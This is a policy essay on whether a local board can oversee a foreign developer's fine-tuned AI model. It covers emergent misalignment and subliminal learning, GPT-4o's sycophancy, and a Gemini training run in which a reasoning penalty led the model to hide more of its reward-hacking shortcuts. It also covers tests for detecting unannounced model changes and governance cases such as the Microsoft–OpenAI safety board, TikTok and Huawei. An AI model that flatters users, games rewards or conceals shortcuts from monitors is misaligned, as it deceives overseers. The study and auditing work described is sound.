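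Betley's team also fine-tuned models on secure code, which did not produce the effect. The bad behaviour also largely disappeared when the team presented the same vulnerable code as material for a security course. A reviewer who marked each piece of code as safe or unsafe would have given the two insecure datasets the same marks, but they produced very different models. One explanation is that the model treats the data as evidence about what sort of author would write it, and someone who supplies flawed code to an unsuspecting user is a worse character than a teacher who supplies it on request.

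Later work suggests that checking a sample of the data is also unreliable. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), training on one selected 5% of the harmful data led to misaligned answers up to 60% of the time, while a different 5% led to only 20%. Board members who read a few hundred random examples would learn that the data contained bad answers, but not whether those were the damaging ones. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) found that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more domains made the broad misbehaviour worse. In the same study, suppressing a particular pattern of internal activity throughout fine-tuning cut that misbehaviour from 27.7% to zero, but only whoever runs the training can do this.

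Suppose the telephone company supplies call-centre recordings in which staff steer callers towards expensive tariffs. The local members might approve them as ordinary customer service. Nobody knows whether training on this sales talk would make an assistant behave worse on other subjects, and the board could not find out by reading the transcripts.

Researchers disagree about how mysterious the effect is. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes it as robust across model families and sizes, but says its cause is still contested. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that it is predictable. They measured how close each test question was to the training data in the original model's internal representation. The fine-tuned model tended to behave worse on closer questions, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and bad behaviour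 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. If they are right, an auditor could use this measurement to work out where to look for trouble, but would need both the training data and the original model to make it.

Some training data would pass any reading. Alex Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that a model can pick up a trait from text that has no visible connection with it, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes a typical experiment:

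1. The researchers take a model and instruct it to love cats. This is the teacher.
2. They ask the teacher for something unrelated, such as sequences of numbers.
3. They filter out anything that refers to the trait on the surface.
4. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining examples.
5. They put 50 questions to the student, such as what its favourite animal is, and count how often it names cats.

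The student model often comes to share the teacher model's preference, even though it was fine-tuned only on numbers the teacher generated. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) warns that harmless-looking data may cause unintended behaviour in this way, and that people who inspect the data for meaning may not notice the problem.

The speech venture could meet the conditions for this transfer. Little text in its language is online, so the developer might have one of its own models write practice conversations. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), the transfer is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same model, as they probably would here. Native speakers could check every conversation and find nothing wrong, even if the transfer occurred.

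The danger from subliminal learning may be limited to one method of fine-tuning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a cheap method that trains a small set of added numbers and leaves the original weights unchanged. That would reassure a board only if its developer used another method, and LoRA is an obvious choice for a low-budget local version. Inspecting the weights can also reveal traits that aren't visible in the training data. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identified subliminally learned traits directly from the LoRA numbers, without looking at the data.

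### What insiders missed

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 fits poorly with the sceptic's second premise, which suggests that a developer knows what its model does and decides how much to disclose. In its account of the update, OpenAI explains how a flattering model got through the company's own review.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Results on its standard tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy, even though the *Model Spec* discourages it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not mention flattery.

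A board reading a summary of this evidence would almost certainly have approved the update, because the scores were good and users were happy. The only warning was a vague unease among a few testers, the kind of detail a summary leaves out. Even a fully honest developer could not have given the board a sycophancy score, because there wasn't one. The board might not have heard about the update beforehand anyway, since OpenAI expected it to be fairly subtle and did not announce it proactively.

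A summary of one training run at Google could have misled the board. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs that the model is taking shortcuts to a high score. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning too. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the model's use of words associated with shortcuts fell by 61% over the run. But signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

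If the signs in the solutions are a fair measure of the total, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start of the run there were about 126 at the end. The number of silent ones roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to about 46. A board told only that talk of shortcuts had fallen by 61% would have concluded that the model was becoming more honest.

Google was analysing a small run that was not part of any product, so no customer encountered the result. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run that had no visible reasoning for the penalty to act on, so the penalty probably caused the change. The engineers found the problem by comparing the reasoning with the solutions. A local member could have asked for the same comparison without knowing how to train a model, but would have had to suspect that the reasoning and solutions might differ.

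Both episodes weaken the second premise, because a developer can't control information it doesn't have. But they don't help the board much, because its members would have received results from the same incomplete tests as the insiders, with less time to question them.

### Testing for unannounced changes

Even a well-informed approval is of little use if the developer later serves a different model, which may happen by accident. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) notes that faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded some of Claude's answers in 2025. The faults went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to one model.

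Outsiders can test for such changes without seeing the weights. The simplest approach is to collect answers to the same questions on two dates and test whether one model could plausibly have produced both sets. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) framed the problem this way. A model's answers vary randomly, so a few differences don't prove that it has changed, and comparing enough long answers takes a lot of resources.

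Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found a much cheaper way. A model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Before choosing a token, it gives every candidate a probability, and some services will report the logarithms of the highest ones. The researchers send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply and record these figures. They do this ten times on each date, because the figures wobble slightly even when the model stays the same. Then they average the figures for each token and calculate

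S = (1/n) × Σ |average before − average after|

where n is the number of different tokens observed. A large S suggests a change. To decide what counts as large, they mix the twenty replies together, split them at random into two groups of ten and calculate S again, many times over. If only 5 of 1,000 random splits give a value as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

The method could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for the older method, which compares whole answers. The researchers monitored 189 services for more than four months and found 37 likely changes.

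The local members would have to set the threshold carefully, because hourly checks add up to 8,760 tests a year, and a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 88 false alarms. The members could repeat each suspicious test before accusing anyone.

Only 23% of the services the researchers could reach through one large gateway reported the probabilities. For the others, the 2026 method needs only the replies. It looks for prompts on which two possible first tokens are almost exactly tied. With randomness set to its minimum, the model usually gives the same first token every time, but on these prompts it switches between the two. A tiny change in the weights can break the tie and stop the switching. The researchers tried the method on 131 services and found suitable prompts on most of them, usually with fewer than 1,500 requests. Ordinary callers can't adjust the randomness, so the telephone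 company would need text access to the model behind its assistant.

These tests have several blind spots:

- They show that something changed, but not what. New hardware can set off the alarm just as new training can.
- Changes made with LoRA were hard to detect for every method that the 2025 study compared, and a developer may well use LoRA for a local version.
- Two matching samples show only that the model is the same as before. If the developer served the wrong version from the first day, the members would be comparing it with itself.
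- A developer could recognise the test prompts and send them to the approved version, while callers got another.

A trusted copy of the approved model would deal with the third problem. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test that runs such a copy locally and checks how highly the copy ranks the tokens the service produced. Disguising test prompts as ordinary calls would help with the fourth, but would make each test less sensitive.

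The members may care more about whether the model got worse than about whether it changed. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) describes a test for this. The auditor chooses a behaviour to score and a tolerance, and the test raises an alarm only when the behaviour moves by more than the tolerance. The test limits the rate of false alarms even if the auditor checks the results after every batch. For example, the telephone company could ignore a one-point change in misheard rural calls and demand an explanation for a five-point change.

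### Two meetings a year

Good evidence also has to arrive in time. If the speech venture's board met twice a year and the model were updated at GPT-4o's pace of about five major updates a year, the board would review two or three versions at each meeting. The members could handle that number, but a version finished at a random time would wait three months on average for a vote.

A faster developer would overwhelm the board. If it produced three versions every two months, the board would have nine to review at each meeting. With eight decisions per version, that makes 72 decisions, which leaves less than seven minutes for each in an eight-hour meeting. By the time the board approved an average version, the developer would have four or five newer ones.

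Emergencies move even faster. In April 2025, about five days passed between the start of the GPT-4o update's rollout and the end of its rollback. A board that met on two fixed dates a year would have had roughly a 3% chance of meeting in that time. Nobody would want a board to delay the fixes OpenAI made. The company first changed the model's standing instructions, late on the Sunday night, and began restoring the old version the next day.

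Delay also hurts the local partner. If every release waits for a vote, rural callers will get improvements months after customers elsewhere, and the local members will come under pressure to approve versions without careful review.

This arithmetic applies to meetings, but a board can test models without meeting. The members could agree in advance what a version must achieve, have a computer test each candidate as it appears, and meet only about those that fail. Sheshadri and colleagues' investigator worked without human supervision, and the change-detection tests run hourly. The board would then spend its time choosing the tests and pass marks, which change more slowly than the models do. It would still be slow to notice a new kind of fault that its tests didn't cover, as OpenAI was with flattery.

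### What local members may know better

For many of the speech venture's decisions, people can judge a model without understanding how it works, contrary to the assumption in the sceptic's first premise. A farmer's daughter who listens to the assistant answer her father can tell whether its answers fit what he said, while the engineer who trained it may not speak the dialect.

Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues (2025) likewise argue in *Participatory AI* that communities have little hope of influencing the training of the largest models, which takes too much money and computing. Fine-tuning is more open to them, they argue, because knowledge of a particular field or place shapes the data and determines whether the result suits local practice. They cite a project that built machine translation for more than 30 African languages, in which people without formal training made scientific contributions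 and helped create new datasets and tests. They also cite research showing that most participation comes late in development, after the core decisions. No study seems to have directly compared how local members and developers judge the same fine-tuned model, so the case for local knowledge rests mainly on examples like these.

A telephone company can easily measure common faults. Suppose the current version mishears 8% of rural calls and the new one mishears 12%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the members need about 880 calls for each version, and probably fewer if they play the same recordings to both. Someone who understands the dialect well has to transcribe each call, which takes patience. If the local partner also had a contractual right to use its own test set, the developer could no longer decide which faults to count.

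Local knowledge can help with hidden behaviour too. In *AuditBench*, the investigator often had useful evidence but failed to guess what it meant. One model was selectively sceptical about laws to regulate AI. The investigator found this in one version of the model in 1 of 16 runs using ordinary conversation, and in 8 of 16 when a tool for reading the model's internals drew attention to AI regulation as a topic. A local member who knows which border dispute or religious minority is sensitive could supply that sort of hint without a tool.

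Local members also now have more reason to raise a vague doubt. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI committed to blocking launches over poor behaviour based on people's impressions, even when the numbers look good. The commitment covers only the company's own review and gives a joint board no rights, but in making it OpenAI conceded that a native speaker's sense that something is off can be evidence.

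Board members may not have this knowledge themselves. Telephone executives tend to live in the capital, and they may understand rural callers little better than the developer does. The board would have to recruit listeners from the villages and trust their reports. Local appointees may also be poor judges of faults that suit them, such as answers that flatter the government or the telephone company.

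Local listeners also can't reliably detect rare faults. If the assistant does something dangerous in one call out of 10,000, the members would have to check about 30,000 calls to have a 95% chance of hearing it at least once. Even then, they could miss a fault that appears only for certain callers if the sample didn't include those callers. To find such faults, the members would need a specialist auditor with wider access to the model.

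## Approval rights: the Microsoft and OpenAI safety board

The sceptic's third premise is that the developer, because it runs the servers, can release a bad version even if the speech venture's local members learn of it in time, understand what is wrong with it and refuse it. The joint Microsoft and OpenAI safety board has reviewed some of the world's best-known models before release, and former insiders have described under oath how the two companies treated it.

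Microsoft and OpenAI have been partners since 2019, and OpenAI has developed new models on Microsoft's supercomputers. In 2021 the two companies set up the procedures for a joint Deployment Safety Board. It was separate from OpenAI's board of directors, which governed the company and could dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman.

### What the safety board reviewed

The main document on the safety board is a statement that Microsoft (2023) prepared for the British government's AI Safety Summit. The companies had agreed on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model needed a review before its first release or its use in another product. Staff then prepared a file for the safety board on how they had found, measured and reduced risks. The file could cover deliberate attacks on the model and tests by outsiders. The board also considered what the model could do. Afterwards Microsoft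 ran its own review of each product that used the model, since a product can have safeguards that the model alone lacks.

Several leading models, including GPT-4, went through this process. But Microsoft's description of the board does not specify the number of seats, a voting rule or a veto. Microsoft was also describing its own safety work to a government, so it had an obvious reason to present that work well.

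If the speech venture copied this arrangement, its local members would have a narrow approval right. They would review a model at release, the sixth of the eight decisions, after the engineers had chosen the data and the reward. A capability threshold would also be the wrong trigger for that review. An assistant that understands people in the capital better than people in the villages might be no more capable than its predecessor, in which case the board would never review it.

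### Three features, one approval

In winter 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. This comes from *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal, who relied on insiders' accounts.

Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz gave a similar account in The New Yorker in April 2026. They reported that Toner had asked for the documentation and that one of the unapproved features would have let customers fine-tune GPT-4. According to Tech Brew, their evidence included memos by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, and notes by Dario Amodei, who once led its safety work. Amodei left OpenAI in 2020, so his notes can't be evidence for any claim about GPT-4.

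OpenAI was deciding whether to offer fine-tuning as a service, in which customers supply examples and OpenAI's machines train a separate version of the model on them. One approval of this feature could allow thousands of training runs that the safety board would never see. The episode is therefore evidence about who controls access to fine-tuning, but it provides very little evidence about who controls the data or the reward in any one run.

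The accounts also don't clearly show a company defying a refusal. The safety board had either turned down the other two features or not yet decided on them, and the accounts don't establish whether OpenAI launched either without its consent. The false report went to OpenAI's directors. Altman may have been mistaken rather than dishonest, because the accounts are better evidence of what Toner found than of what Altman knew.

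Toner's check is encouraging for a board without engineers because she did not need to know how GPT-4 worked. To find out what the safety board had approved, she needed its records and someone willing to hand them over. A minister who hears that the speech venture's board has approved a version could ask for the minutes in the same way.

### The test in India

Also in 2022, Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India before the safety board had cleared it. The users did not know, and OpenAI had advised against the test, according to Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, a summary of the New Yorker investigation.

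*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* also relates that Altman did not tell OpenAI's directors about the test. An employee took one of them, Tasha McCauley, aside as she was leaving a meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. The blogger thezvi quotes this passage from The New Yorker in *OpenAI #16*, along with a remark by Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI: "It just was kind of completely ignored."

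The evidence that the test took place without clearance is fairly strong. Hilton spoke on the record, and Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, testified about the test in May 2026 in OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and the company. The claim that OpenAI advised against the test is weaker, because it comes from a second-hand report and reflects well on OpenAI.

Campbell thought that the model itself posed no great risk, but she worried about the precedent, because more powerful models will need safety procedures that companies reliably follow. Her concern seems right, since companies will be most tempted to skip a review when a model looks harmless, and the review is partly meant to check whether it is. thezvi considers this test more harmful, arguing that it permanently put the idea of Sydney, the Bing chatbot's notorious persona, into the text from which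 later models learn. That is one commentator's opinion and hard to check, but if he is right, no later vote could have undone the damage.

The companies' known responses at the trial did little to explain the episode. Microsoft's lawyers kept asking witnesses to confirm that Microsoft had not been present at the events they described, as Lopatto (2026) noted in live courtroom coverage. Altman rejected Musk's wider charge that OpenAI and Microsoft had tried to "steal a charity", according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

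OpenAI had developed GPT-4, knew it better and reportedly objected, but Microsoft had the model running in its own search engine and went ahead. Ignorance alone does not explain this, since both companies employed people who could understand a safety report. More training for the safety board's members would not have helped, because Microsoft did not wait for their answer.

Indian users had no seat on the safety board. Even if Microsoft had waited for clearance, two American companies would have decided between themselves whether to try the model on people in India. The speech venture's board would be better in this respect because the telephone company's appointees would have some reason to speak for the callers, even if imperfectly.

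### A disputed exemption

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, described another episode in a video deposition for the Musk trial. She said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the safety board. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth, Murati answered "No", TechYes (2026) reported. She had checked with Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's top lawyer, whose account did not match Altman's. According to AI Directory, she then made sure the model went through the board anyway.

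Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended in court that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none, Piedmont Exedra reported. If Molo meant the same model Murati did, his claim conflicts with her account, in which the review went ahead. Her account deserves more weight because she had been involved and was under oath, while Molo was putting a premise to an expert witness. The witness, the law professor David Schizer, replied that a company's directors could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe.

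### Being told, being asked and being obeyed

These episodes went wrong at different points. To constrain a developer, a board needs an accurate account of each decision, a chance to answer before the developer acts, and a developer that stops when the board refuses. OpenAI's directors didn't have an accurate account, because Altman misinformed them about the GPT-4 features. The safety board didn't have a chance to answer, because Microsoft ran its test in India without asking it.

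No public account describes the safety board refusing a release and one of the companies going ahead anyway. The third premise is about that situation, so this case does not confirm it. But a developer that can skip the board's review has less need to defy the board, and a skipped review produces no refusal to record.

A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Let a be the chance that the speech venture's developer asks the board before releasing a harmful version, r the chance that the members then recognise the harm and refuse, and c the chance that the developer complies. The chance that the board stops the version is

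a × r × c

With invented values of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the board stops 36% of harmful versions. Training the members to raise r from 0.5 to 0.75 would increase this to 54%. If the developer then asked the board about only half of the harmful versions, the figure would fall to 30%, lower than before the training.

A developer can submit most of its releases for review and still withhold the ones the board would refuse. Suppose it releases 100 versions and submits 90, leaving out the only ten the board would refuse. The board has then reviewed 90% of releases without stopping any of those ten. Its members can discover this only if someone tells them about the releases they did not review, as the employee told McCauley about India.

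### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's directors used their strongest formal power in November 2023, when they fired Altman. They had come to distrust him for several reasons, including the report on the GPT-4 features and the silence about India. According to the Daily Journal, Toner testified that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media.

On 16 November OpenAI's directors voted to dismiss Altman, but they were reluctant to explain why. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* describes a meeting at which Murati and other executives told the directors to explain their decision or resign within 30 minutes, or the executive team would quit. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees signed a letter threatening to leave, and the directors reversed their decision. McCauley resigned after Altman's return.

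At Arm China, the directors could not carry out their vote to remove the chief executive because he kept the company seal. OpenAI's directors did remove their chief executive, but they could not run the company without its staff. They also weakened their position by explaining so little, and the dismissal might have lasted if they had argued for it better. The speech venture's local members would be in a weaker position from the start, because they cannot dismiss the developer's chief executive and the developer's engineers do not work for them.

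### The case for the safety board

The safety board may have done more good than these episodes suggest. It reviewed several leading models, and it was not simply agreeing to everything, since it had approved only one of three contested features when Altman told the directors that it had approved them all. Murati, a senior executive at the company, got a model reviewed after Altman had told her that a review was unnecessary. According to Lopatto, even Toner, who had voted to dismiss Altman, said that the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time.

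The known bypasses are also few: one test in India without clearance, and one false claim of an exemption, which apparently failed. Farrow and Marantz conducted more than 100 interviews, and Musk's lawyers had a strong motive to look for further examples. If the companies had routinely ignored the safety board, these investigators would probably have found more cases.

Altman did not tell even OpenAI's directors about the Indian test, although he spent many hours briefing them. Much of the public detail emerged only after a leadership crisis and a lawsuit, and few joint boards will receive that much attention. Without a count of the releases that needed review, outsiders also cannot tell how often the companies complied.

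The outcome of the trial does not settle whether the companies skipped a safety review. The court ruled against Musk, according to KQED, but the lawsuit was about whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable purpose. Some of the witnesses also had reasons to be critical. Toner and McCauley had lost a dispute with Altman, and Murati had since founded her own AI company.

The safety board probably did affect releases when someone inside OpenAI insisted on using it. Murati was senior enough to insist and could check Altman's claim with a lawyer lower in the hierarchy. The telephone company would need a similar ally inside the developer but has no way to appoint one.

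### Whether the safety board still exists

The safety board's current status is unclear, and neither company appears to have announced its end. Reports of Murati's testimony describe it as OpenAI's own board. That may be loose wording, or Microsoft's role may have diminished by then.

OpenAI has since built a review system that it controls alone. In December 2023, a month after Altman's dismissal and return, it announced an internal Safety Advisory Group that would send its reviews of safety reports to the company's leadership and directors at the same time. OpenAI's plan, as quoted by ETV Bharat, lets the leadership make decisions and the directors reverse them. This addresses the earlier failure to inform the directors, who no longer have to rely on the chief executive for an account of the safety findings. But the leadership does not need the directors' approval in advance, and the directors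 can only reverse its decisions afterwards.

In May 2024, OpenAI added a Safety and Security Committee made up of its directors, which oversees major model releases, according to OpenAI (2025). Altman left the committee later that year. Fortune (2025) reported that an agreement between OpenAI and California's attorney general gave Zico Kolter, the committee's head, the right to attend all meetings of the for-profit company's board. Kolter said the agreements with state officials largely confirmed the committee's existing powers.

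OpenAI can also stop a release on its own. In September 2026 it held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model over safety concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). This is evidence that internal review can hold back a release, but it does not help a partner stop one that OpenAI favours. Microsoft has invested billions of dollars in OpenAI but has no publicly known vote in either of the newer bodies.

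In 2023, Microsoft described a separate review of its own products, which lets it decline to put a model into Bing even if OpenAI releases the same model elsewhere. The telephone company could similarly refuse a model if the assistant needs the company's network or licence to reach callers.

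## Custody of the weights, the servers and the licence

The telephone company can refuse the assistant altogether if the developer needs the company's network or licence. The speech venture's board has the more precise task of stopping one version while another keeps running. The sceptic's third premise is that whoever runs the servers can act despite a refusal.

That is true of the speech venture as its founders set it up, with everything on the developer's machines. But talk of controlling AI "infrastructure" often runs together four things that different parties can hold:

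1. The weights. Anyone with a usable copy can keep an old version, test it and, with suitable computers, run it.
2. The servers. Whoever operates them determines which version answers the next call, which is how Microsoft could run its test in India.
3. The intellectual property. The owner can license the model to others, set conditions and go to court if they break them.
4. The updates. Somebody has to write the next version and repair faults in the current one.

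Custody, in this broad sense, means holding something that a decision needs to take effect. An intellectual property right is custody only in a loose sense, because its owner may have to wait for a court to enforce it.

Custody of the training data gives little control over the finished model, so it is not on the list. *Govern the Model, Not Only the Data* (Perry, Boudiaf and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of recordings that 15 British choirs helped to create for AI training. The choirs consented to the training, but they don't decide who may adapt the resulting model or what happens to it after the exhibition closes. The paper's evidence consists of examples from the arts, but the telephone company would be in much the same position once the developer had trained on its recordings.

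### TikTok's American joint venture

In TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC, formed in January 2026, the local side has far more than the telephone company does. The Chinese company ByteDance built TikTok, a video app with more than 200 million American users by the venture's count. The venture resulted from a law Congress passed in 2024 that required ByteDance to give up the American business or see the app banned. The law's supporters feared that the Chinese government could obtain Americans' data or influence what they watched.

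Three managing investors each hold 15% of the TikTok joint venture, according to Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*. They are the investment firm Silver Lake, the cloud company Oracle, and MGX, a fund based in the United Arab Emirates. ByteDance keeps 19.9%, and a group of smaller investors holds the remaining 35.1%. ByteDance is still the largest single shareholder (Trivium China, 2026), but its stake is just below the 20% at which the 2024 law would treat the venture as foreign-controlled.

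The board has seven members, most of them American. One is Shou Chew, the chief executive of TikTok's global business. Five others come from Silver Lake, Oracle, MGX and two more investment firms, and the seventh is an independent director who chairs the security committee. If ByteDance is the technical partner and the new investors are the local partner, the technical partner has one seat in seven, compared with the telephone company's four in eight.

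The board appointed Adam Presser as the venture's chief executive. He and the new chief security officer had both worked at TikTok. Yan and Gray measure control by who nominates the senior managers, and by that measure the local side is in control. But the people who know how to run the app learned it from the technical partner, and the same would probably be true in an AI venture.

### What the venture holds and what ByteDance kept

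Oracle hosts the American users' data and the recommendation algorithm, which chooses the videos each person sees. The venture says it will "retrain, test, and update" the algorithm on American data, review the source code with Oracle's help and make the final decisions on content moderation. TikTok's global business keeps advertising, marketing and e-commerce, and manages how the American app connects with TikTok elsewhere.

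The announcement left unclear who would own the algorithm. Trivium China cites a December 2025 memo in which Chew told staff that ByteDance would keep the intellectual property and license it to the venture for a fee. Legis1 gives the same account of ownership in its report on an analysis by the Congressional Research Service, which advises American legislators. *Why China's ByteDance could be a big winner in its TikTok deal* (Gordon, 2026) mentions a Bloomberg report that the fee might reach half of the venture's American profits.

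ByteDance was not free to sell the algorithm on its own. China had maintained that the algorithm must by law remain under Chinese control, according to Fortune (2026), and Gordon adds that an outright sale would have needed Beijing's approval. An AI developer's home government could similarly limit what the developer may hand over to a foreign partner, even if the developer is willing to share more.

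The local side therefore has the servers and a running copy of the algorithm, while ByteDance has the intellectual property. It is less clear whether the venture can refuse a new version from ByteDance. Sifaoui (2026), in *The TikTok saga*, writes that Oracle can audit the algorithm but can't change it alone or prevent updates that come from ByteDance's intellectual property. Sifaoui gives no source for this, and the venture has not published the licence. A company that runs the servers can ordinarily decline to install an update, but a contract might make declining a breach, and the technology might make it impractical. A board would need to know which of these obstacles it faced.

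Local custody also has risks, because the people who can keep out a foreign partner's distortions can introduce their own. Within days of the deal, users accused the venture of suppressing videos critical of President Trump, and California's governor ordered an investigation. The venture blamed a power failure at an American data centre.

### Who retrains the algorithm

On 6 March 2026 the venture's general counsel told the White House in a letter that the venture was retraining, testing and updating the algorithm. In July the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel quoted the letter in *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026), which concluded that federal employees could use the app at work, partly because ByteDance no longer "developed" an app whose most critical component the venture was revising. In August Vought's *Rescission of M-23-13* (2026) relied on that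 opinion to lift the ban on using the app on government devices.

This is weak evidence about who does the work. The government lawyers relied on the venture's own letter for the facts, and the opinion doesn't discuss the licence. They conceded that different facts could cast doubt on their reading of the law. Their reasoning would also make the telephone company the developer of any model it had fine-tuned, even if it could not have built the model itself and depended on someone else to repair it.

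*Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend* (Ballou, 2026) gives the opposite account. In it, two investors in TikTok's competitors and an anonymous former employee of a US ByteDance company ask a court to make the government enforce the 2024 law. They allege that the venture has too few engineers to run its own app or machine learning and relies on ByteDance staff to maintain the code. They say its data scientists are mostly new and need help from ByteDance staff, including some in China, to write searches of American data. They also allege that the two companies jointly approve new features, including the collection of users' precise locations.

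These allegations are unproven. The investors own shares that might rise if the deal fell apart, and the former employee lost a job in the restructuring. But TikTok made a similar claim in court in 2024, when it argued that new engineers would need years to learn the source code well enough to maintain it. TikTok also had a motive, since it was trying to show that a sale was impossible. Still, the venture's critics and its former owner have both described the same dependence, which is awkward for the venture.

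Both accounts may be partly true. The venture's staff could start each training run on Oracle's machines while ByteDance's engineers write the training program. Likewise, the general counsel's letter says that ByteDance personnel may not directly access data in the secure American system, while the lawsuit alleges that the venture's staff send them the results of searches, which a rule against direct access would not necessarily prevent.

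Markey (2026), an American senator who had opposed the 2024 law, asked Presser in a letter of 29 May whether ByteDance or the venture would design, train and fine-tune each licensed model. He also asked whether the retraining covered the whole system or only parts of it, when it would finish, and whether ByteDance had handed over the code once or would go on overseeing it. The venture has to write its own updates if ByteDance handed over the code only once, or check the new code if ByteDance keeps sending it.

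Retraining the algorithm might not show much independence. FDD's *Newly Signed Deal Offers Pathway for Chinese Company ByteDance* (2026), a critical brief from a Washington research institute, states that TikTok had already retrained it on American data before the deal. If so, a change the venture made against ByteDance's wishes would be more useful evidence, but no public account describes one.

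### Two billion lines of code

The venture's other safeguard is source code review. Markey cites a Justice Department official's estimate that TikTok's algorithms contain two billion lines of code, which Oracle thought would take three years to review. That would mean reviewing about 1.8 million lines every day. The official also doubted that even a complete review could show whether ByteDance would use a feature for commercial or malicious purposes. The government was defending the 2024 law in court at the time and had reason to stress the difficulty, but FDD also reports that earlier audits stalled because of the size of the code.

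Markey adds a hypothetical case in which ByteDance hides a malicious change inside an urgent security repair. The venture could install it at once and risk manipulation, or review it properly and leave users exposed in the meantime. The venture would have custody of the servers and the right to refuse the repair, but refusing would be dangerous. The same problem could arise without malice, for example if a repair to the speech assistant also made it worse at understanding rural callers.

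### What carries over to a language model

The comparison with a language model has limits because TikTok's algorithm chooses videos rather than writing answers. A recommendation system has to keep learning as people upload new videos and viewers' tastes change. A speech assistant with frozen weights would still understand most of its callers a year later, so its local operator could refuse updates for longer than TikTok's venture could.

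The core program that runs a language model can be fairly short, so the telephone company's engineers might well be able to read it. But most of the model's behaviour comes from the weights, which are harder to inspect. Even if the engineers found no problems in the program, they would know little about how the model treats rural callers.

A right to retrain may be worth less for a language model, because fine-tuning usually leaves much of the original model's behaviour in place. If the telephone company fine-tuned the developer's model on its own servers, it could change the dialect and style of the answers, but the model would still have faults from its original training that neither side had noticed.

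The four kinds of custody can also be separate in an AI venture. The venture can run a model on local machines under a foreign licence and have the right to retrain it, but lack enough people who know how. TikTok's venture suggests that a large majority of board seats doesn't make up for a shortage of engineers.

### Huawei in Britain

The British government had longer experience of inspecting without the power to block. Huawei, a Chinese manufacturer, supplied equipment for Britain's telephone networks. In 2010 it opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Oxfordshire, where security-cleared British staff could examine its products and source code. Huawei owned and funded the centre. An oversight board followed in 2014, chaired by a senior British cybersecurity official, with a Huawei executive as deputy chair and members from government and the telephone companies.

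It was a mixed board, much like the speech venture's, and it reported problems even though the supplier was represented on it. Its first annual reports were reassuring, but in 2018 it said it could give only limited assurance that the risks to national security were under control, and it repeated that judgement in 2019 and 2020. In its 2019 report, the board gave specific examples of bad engineering. Inspectors had found 70 full copies of a common encryption library in one version of a product for mobile networks. The copies were of four different versions of the library, some of them old. British officials did not attribute such defects to the Chinese state.

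Even with the source code, the inspectors had trouble establishing that it was the code running in the networks. They had to compile it and check that the result matched the program Huawei had shipped, which Huawei's untidy methods made difficult. A board that examines a set of weights must likewise establish that the same weights are being used to answer users' requests.

The findings had little effect on Huawei. It promised a software improvement programme with an initial budget of $2 billion, but the board reported in 2019 that there had been no material progress on the problems from the year before. In 2020 the board reported limited progress, as well as serious flaws that the centre had found in fixed-line equipment. Those flaws forced British operators to take unusual precautions. Huawei repaired them but introduced another major flaw in the process. The operators had custody of the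 equipment and could have declined the repair, but that would have left the original flaws in place.

The board could advise the government but could not stop a sale. In January 2020, after the board had given only limited assurance in two reports, ministers decided to let Huawei supply part of the 5G network. They reversed this in July, banning purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of the year and ordering its removal by 2027. The main reason they gave was new American sanctions, which threatened Huawei's supply of chips. The board's reports may have made the ban easier to defend, but the timing suggests they didn't cause it.

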